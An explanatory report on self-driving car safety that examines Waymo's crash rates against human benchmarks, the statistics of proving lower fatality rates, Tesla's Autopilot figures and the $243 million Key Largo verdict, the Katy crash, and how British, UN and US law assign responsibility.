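Waymo publishes its crash record on a regularly updated web page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

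| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected human crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

These figures include crashes that other people caused. With only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the result, but it cannot explain most of the gap between Waymo and the benchmark. A fleet that averaged nine serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only about 2% of the time, and even nine would be 84% below the benchmark.

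The improvement was greatest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. It had seven with pedestrians, presumably including the one in Santa Monica, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Cautious driving does little to prevent another driver from hitting a car that is stopped at a light.

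The result has also held up as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier Waymo paper, which reported 80% fewer injury crashes across 7.1 million miles. The figure is now 82%, across 38 times that distance.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas.

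They also count vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides after 100 miles has done equally well, but it would look twice as bad if it were compared with the number of human crashes per mile.

The choice of human benchmark strongly affects how much safer Waymo appears. Waymo's injury crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but only 65% lower in Los Angeles. Even in Los Angeles, the benchmark would have to be nearly three times the true human rate for Waymo to have no advantage.

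NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for them. This national estimate may be wrong for a particular city, but without the correction the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The researchers make no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

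Crashes that deploy an airbag fall by the same 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The lower injury rate therefore probably isn't just a result of robotaxis often travelling empty and never having a driver who could be hurt.

Other limits of the comparison are harder to correct. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but the mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day. None of the five areas has much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides little evidence about incidents like those in 2026, when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes.

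To match police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so it does not count a collision that a robotaxi causes between two other vehicles. Some harms involve no crash. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A sober and attentive person may want to know how Waymo compares with drivers like them, but researchers cannot calculate those drivers' crash rate directly because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If removing the worst driving halved the human rate of serious crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% lower than the halved rate.

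### Who has checked the figures

Waymo employees wrote the main papers, and the company supplies both the mileage and the crash reports. The results are still more credible than ordinary marketing because the papers passed peer review, the human data come from public records, and anyone can download Waymo's crash list and repeat the calculation. Hiding an injury crash would also be risky, as the criminal case against Cruise showed.

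Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Newer cars therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage. Swiss Re has its own expertise and data, but the study is not fully independent because Waymo staff co-wrote it.

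*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage figures from companies. If a fleet is especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, those should make up a smaller share of its crashes. The results agree in direction with Waymo's, though this method cannot show how often the cars crash.

An earlier study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding (2024), of the University of Central Florida, is less favourable to automated vehicles in some respects. It matched their crashes with crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but were about five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning. Much of the data came from older test vehicles with a human on board, so the results may not apply to today's robotaxis.

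### Why deaths are harder to compare

About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet can go a very long way without a death even if it is no safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safer in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is r per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is

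e^(−r × n)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this probability must be at most 5% when r is the human rate. That requires r × n to be at least ln 20, which is about 3, and so

n ≈ 3 / r

At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. NHTSA's estimate for 2025 is about 1.1, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles, almost exactly the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

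But the formula requires a record without deaths, and at least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver ran into a line of cars at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another driver then hit the motorcyclist and fled. As far as is known, neither Waymo caused the crash it was in.

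Each death raises the mileage needed to reach the same confidence:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 572 million miles around the end of 2027, if nobody else died.

This test is slightly too strict, because the national rate counts each death once even when two vehicles were involved. A typical fatal crash involves about one and a half vehicles, so human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes at a rate nearer 1.6 per 100 million miles. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would then need about 390 million miles to pass.

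Other people caused both crashes, but if they are excluded for that reason, the human benchmark must leave out blameless drivers too. If half of the vehicles in fatal crashes are blameless, the benchmark falls to 0.8 and Waymo needs about 375 million miles without causing a death. With either method, Waymo is probably close to the necessary distance but has not reached it. All these figures use a national rate that includes rural roads and freeways, which differ from the streets where Waymo mostly drives.

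Showing that a fleet is no worse than human drivers is much easier than measuring its death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers need data on about 96 deaths, because the uncertainty in a count is roughly its square root. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for that many deaths to occur. Waymo therefore groups deaths with serious injuries instead of publishing a separate comparison for them. Its very low rate of serious crashes is a good, though indirect, reason to expect fewer deaths too.

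### What Tesla's figures measure

In November 2025, Tesla also reported about one major collision per 5 million miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on, compared with about one per 700,000 miles for US drivers. The ratio is similar to Waymo's, but a human was supervising the Tesla, so the figures don't show how safe the car would be driving on its own.

If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 50,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100, the car will crash once every 5 million miles. Without the driver, it would crash every 50,000 miles, 14 times as often as the average American driver. Tesla's collision rate could therefore result from excellent software or from poor software with attentive drivers.

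The mix of roads can also make a driving system look safer than it is. If human drivers crash once every 4 million miles on freeways and once every million miles elsewhere, someone who drives the same distance on both will average one crash every 1.6 million miles. A system that has no effect on safety, but that drivers use on freeways for 90% of its miles, will average one every 3.1 million miles, nearly twice as good. Drivers may also switch the system off when the weather or traffic becomes difficult, which leaves it with the easier miles.

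Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and their automatic emergency braking would prevent some crashes even with Full Self-Driving off. A fair comparison would count crashes of the same severity in Teslas with Full Self-Driving on and off, on the same roads and with similar drivers. Tesla has not released enough data for outsiders to do this.

The public cannot always see the full crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the system was within its design limits. Tesla has routinely asked for all three. Waymo generally lets NHTSA publish its descriptions, so outsiders can read its account of the May 2026 collision in Austin. They had much less information when two Teslas stopped on freeways in Florida and Arizona. Waymo notes that NHTSA has also changed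 what it collects, dropping the postcode from its form in June 2025 and restoring it that September.

Even complete reports would not be enough to calculate a crash rate, because companies do not have to include their mileage. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* points out that Tesla's large share of the Level 2 reports reflects the size of its fleet more than a higher risk per mile.

At least one insurer, Lemonade, has accepted Tesla's case. Axios reports that it examined Tesla's data and halved its rates for driving with Full Self-Driving. This is some evidence of safety, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates risk, but a discount can also be a way to win customers. The discount is for supervised driving, so it doesn't support letting the software drive alone.

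### Whether beating the average human is enough

In *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND study, Kalra and David Groves (2017) argued that if driverless cars are safer than people, every year of delay leads to more deaths. They simulated hundreds of possible futures and compared introducing automated cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of the futures, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Waymo cites the study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

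Part of the gain depends on cars improving faster once they are on the road. The argument also depends on early crashes not turning the public against them. Suppose automated cars replace a tenth of US driving, in which about 3,600 people would otherwise die each year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 360 lives a year, or 3,600 over ten years. Cars that are 90% safer would save 3,240 a year. If a public backlash against the early cars delayed the better ones by just over 13 months, it would cancel the early cars' ten-year gain.

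Cruise's collapse after one crash shows how quickly a company can lose its permission to operate. Koopman warns that the first death clearly caused by a Waymo could threaten the company and perhaps the industry. He has long argued that good statistics will not win public acceptance, and that people will ask whether a competent human would have avoided each crash. British law uses a similar standard, the "careful and competent" driver.

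Judging self-driving cars crash by crash is too strict if one crash that any human would have avoided is enough to reject a car. Software and people make different mistakes, so even a car that prevented nine out of ten crashes would sometimes cause a crash like that. Rejecting it would mean accepting the crashes it would have prevented.

Koopman's objection is stronger when the new crashes injure a particular group of people. His rough estimate, based on limited data, is that Waymo's cars may have been ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, though Waymo had reported no collisions in those incidents. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year, one of them a child crossing to a school bus. If a robotaxi fleet cut the other injuries by 93% but made the school bus injuries ten times as common, it would injure about 17 people. That is 83% fewer in total, but ten of them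 would be children at school buses, up from one.

Most of those children would also cross ordinary streets, where the robotaxis would make them safer, but a child who took the bus every day might still be worse off. A company can often correct a software fault, or keep its cars away from the places where the fault matters, and still prevent the other crashes. This weakens the usual defence of a good average, which is that nobody can have the benefit without the remaining risk.

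## The Key Largo verdict and the law on who answers for a death

A low crash rate doesn't determine who is responsible for a particular death. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for the death of Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla has appealed.

Benavides died in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign, and the Tesla went straight across and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Benavides and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Angulo survived with serious injuries.

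### What the Tesla had detected

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling, lists what the car detected while McGee was reaching for his phone: the stop sign, the line on the road, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. The car sounded no alarm and did not brake, although its collision warning and emergency braking could both work at up to 90 mph.

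McGee got two visual alerts. The first, more than a minute before the crash, warned that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The second appeared 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut off. By then the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe and needed 55 metres to stop under hard braking. Messages on a screen were also little use to McGee while he was looking at the floor.

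To stop in time, a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time would have needed an alarm about 3.5 seconds before impact. According to the owner's manual, the collision warning monitored the road up to 525 feet ahead, a distance the car would cover in 5.8 seconds at that speed. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that the car had detected the obstacles early enough for McGee to avoid the crash or slow down a great deal.

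Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that the detections came from "shadow mode", software that ran in the background to collect data for future features and had no connection to the brakes. Emergency braking on the 2019 car responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. If that is right, the car's perception software worked, but Tesla did not yet rely on it for braking.

Tesla's reason was the risk of false alarms. That is a good argument against braking at 62 mph for every object beside the road, but a weaker one against a chime, because a needless chime does much less harm than needless hard braking. Tesla answers that drivers learn to ignore warnings that come too often.

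### The case against Tesla and its defence

Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a way the maker could foresee. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had three such defects.

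The first alleged defect was that McGee could switch Autopilot on outside the roads that Tesla's manual allowed, as the driver at Delray Beach had. The second was the driver monitoring. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and driving on. On the final trip he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. The third alleged defect was that the car failed to warn of or brake for obstacles it had detected.

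Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. He had stopped at that sign dozens of times, always braking himself, and he knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped with the driver's foot on the accelerator. Under Florida law, a design is judged by what was technically possible when the product was made. Tesla said that more than 70 models then had driver assistance, but that only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it to certain roads and only four used a camera to monitor the driver.

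These figures show that the safeguards were unusual but possible. The NTSB had recommended both kinds in 2017, after the Williston crash. Tesla's point about the accelerator is stronger, because a car that overrules its driver can be dangerous too. But it doesn't address the 23 strikeouts Tesla had recorded before McGee set out that night.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their other expert, Missy Cummings, conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. She thought the stricter lockout from Tesla's 2023 recall would "probably" have suspended him from Autopilot by the day of the crash, but he could then have driven the same road at the same speed without it. McGee's testimony that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle helped to support causation. Judge Beth Bloom held that this was enough for a jury to consider. A crash can have more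 than one legal cause, and a manufacturer has to guard against carelessness it can foresee.

The victims' position also mattered, because Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to any warnings or chosen to rely on Autopilot. By contrast, the plaintiff in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

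### The verdict and the appeal

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owes only its share of the compensation but all of the punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The full amounts for each victim below are calculated from the jury's percentages and the sums reported in The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

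| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately.

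Punitive damages make up $200 million of the award, more than four-fifths of the total. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation, so the amount may depend on whether the court first reduces the compensation to Tesla's 33% share. If it uses the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the $200 million is well within it. If it reduces the compensation first, as Tesla wants, the cap falls to about $128 million and the total award to about $170 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the same amount as the compensation, which it says should be no more than $23 million.

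Economists' standard argument for punitive damages is that ordinary compensation makes careless design too cheap when a company pays for only some of the injuries it is responsible for. If it pays for one in five, multiplying each award by five corrects this. Tesla's total damages are 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be about right if it paid for one such injury in six. Nobody has established the real fraction, though Fortune (2025) notes that crash suits against Tesla have often ended in dismissal or settlement.

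Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states support Tesla. Several business groups do too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls such verdicts an "innovation tax" that will make companies leave out useful safety features. Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers has told the court that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products.

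The business groups are right that a maker shouldn't pay more because it added one safety feature and not another. But Autopilot is also a convenience that lets drivers do less, and the plaintiffs argued that it made drivers less attentive. Tesla last filed in November 2026, and the appeal is still pending.

### The Katy crash and the car's data

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was in the front room. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself. Avila's family sued him and Tesla within days. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026), their lawsuit alleges that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated on its own.

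Drawing on the car's data, the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but also that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. KPRC (2026) reports that investigators found no sign of braking in the minute before the crash, and no stuck pedal, trapped floor mat or mechanical fault.

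Without this data, the crash would look like another failure to detect an obstacle, because a car on a driver-assistance system drove straight into a brick wall. The speed suggested another cause, but only the pedal record showed what it was. Evidence also changed the first explanation of a 2021 Tesla crash near Houston that killed two men. Police believed that nobody had been in the driver's seat until the NTSB found home security video of the owner getting into it, according to Claims Journal's *Automated Steering 'Not Available' on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021).

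The headline of Condon's (2026) article, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, says a human was steering the car, but the NTSB's preliminary account mentions only the accelerator. In McGee's car, pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control but left the automated steering on. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* therefore warns that "overridden" may be misleading in the Katy case too, although McGee pressed the pedal less far, never more than 20% of the way. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or said whether emergency braking was available or should have intervened.

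The record also does not show why the driver pressed the pedal. He told investigators that he had "passed out", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). Tests found no alcohol, street drugs, seizure, stroke or heart attack. Investigators found that he had searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid" in the weeks before the crash. The searches suggest he was impatient with the software, but they are weak evidence of what he was doing that evening.

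Crash data can also be evidence against the manufacturer. The evidence that McGee's car had detected the Tahoe came from the car, and the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing some of that evidence, as Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports. Tesla says the judge rejected the claim that it had acted in bad faith. In Katy, a Tesla executive published the pedal reading weeks before the NTSB did. A company that holds the data can choose which crashes to explain quickly, so investigators need their own access to it.

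### Prosecutions and the moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

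Four crashes show how far this applies to cars:

| Crash | What the human did | Consequences for the human | Consequences for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Looked away while supervising an Uber test car | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' probation | No charges; settled with the victim's family |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Pressed the accelerator while reaching for a phone | $1,000 fine and a civil settlement | 33% of the fault; $243 million, under appeal |
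| Gardena, 2019 | Did not brake for a red light | Pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter; two years' probation | No charges |
| Katy, 2026 | Pressed the accelerator fully | Manslaughter charge, pending | Lawsuit, pending |

Tempe fits Elish's argument best. Uber had removed several safeguards, yet prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. They charged only the operator. But she had some control, because an attentive operator could probably have stopped the car. Her conviction didn't protect Uber's design either, since Uber had changed most of it within nine months of the crash.

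In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people in it. The driver had a hand on the wheel but had not braked for six minutes. He had control in the ordinary sense, because he could have stopped the car at any time. But after six minutes that could have made him complacent, Autopilot let him continue at freeway speed onto a city street, where it wasn't designed to work.

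If the driver pressed the pedal, whether deliberately or by mistake, he was directly controlling the speed, so the Katy crash is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. If he was unconscious, his blame is in doubt, but for a medical reason. Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Electrek reports a possible sentence of two to 20 years.

The Key Largo jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, but Tesla will pay far more than a third of the total damages if the verdict stands. Tesla would say that the blame has shifted from a reckless driver to a company with money.

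Elish's argument is therefore most useful as a warning against stopping at the first person to blame, but it doesn't show that supervisors are innocent. Even when a driver was physically able to brake, a company that designed a role people predictably perform badly shares responsibility. Civil courts can divide fault between the two. Criminal courts don't, but convicting a driver doesn't prevent prosecutors from charging the company too. In these four cases, they charged only individuals.

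### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

When software does all the driving, there may be no human involved closely enough to blame. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this by requiring a company to take responsibility for how a car drives before the government can authorise it as self-driving. This "authorised self-driving entity" is usually the manufacturer or software developer. If the car breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation.

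A car that may need a human to take over has a "user-in-charge", who sits in the driver's seat. While the system is driving, this person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, including speeding or running a red light. They still have to insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts. The immunity ends if the car asks them to take over and they don't respond within the time allowed. If that time were only a second or two, as the Xiaomi driver had in Tongling, the user would be a moral crumple zone, someone who could be blamed for a crash they had little chance to prevent. Cars with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, need a licensed operator to oversee them.

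The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver and resembles Britain's existing legal test for careless driving, which judges a driver against a competent and careful one. The phrase leaves open whether regulators should judge a fleet by its overall record or crash by crash.

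A 2018 British law requires the insurer to pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, and lets the insurer then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, Benavides's family waited more than six years for a verdict and are still waiting for the appeal.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This covers conduct like Cruise's report to NHTSA, which left out the dragging. But the Act creates no offence of killing someone through a badly designed driving program. A company that was honest about a poor system would mostly face regulatory penalties, unless prosecutors could use general laws such as corporate manslaughter.

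The Act would not have changed the legal position of the drivers in Key Largo, Gardena or Katy. Level 2 cars can't qualify as self-driving under it, so their drivers have no immunity. In June 2025 the government said pilot passenger services without a safety driver could begin in spring 2026. It planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### The UN regulation and US law

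Many countries, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union, approve new car models under shared UN regulations. Regulation 157, the first on Level 3 driving, took effect in January 2021. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, originally at up to 60 km/h and now at up to 130. Such a system normally has to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts an emergency stop. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. The car must also record when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over, which would settle some disputes after a crash.

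In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it on for a vote in June. It would require manufacturers to build a documented safety case, manage safety throughout a system's life and report problems that arise on the road. Like Regulation 157, it compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. These rules determine whether a car may go on sale, but each country still decides who pays or goes to prison after a crash.

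The United States has no equivalent of Britain's Act. State law decides most claims for injury and death, and under federal law, meeting a federal safety standard does not exempt a company from such claims. States differ on who counts as the operator. Florida treats the automated system as the operator while it is on. A 2017 Texas law treats the system's owner as the operator for traffic offences. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

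A robotaxi company will find it harder than Tesla did to blame a driver, because its cars have none. It can still blame other road users, and an injured person may have to prove negligence or a defect. Cruise's $8 million payment shows that a company may settle when the evidence against it is damaging enough, but a settlement gives later victims no ruling to rely on.

A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver assistance stalled in March 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), though its sponsor can bring it back. The Key Largo appeal may have a similar effect if Tesla wins on the ground that a driver who overrides the system is the only legal cause. If Tesla wins only a lower punitive award, a jury may still hold manufacturers partly responsible for a driver they knew was not paying attention.
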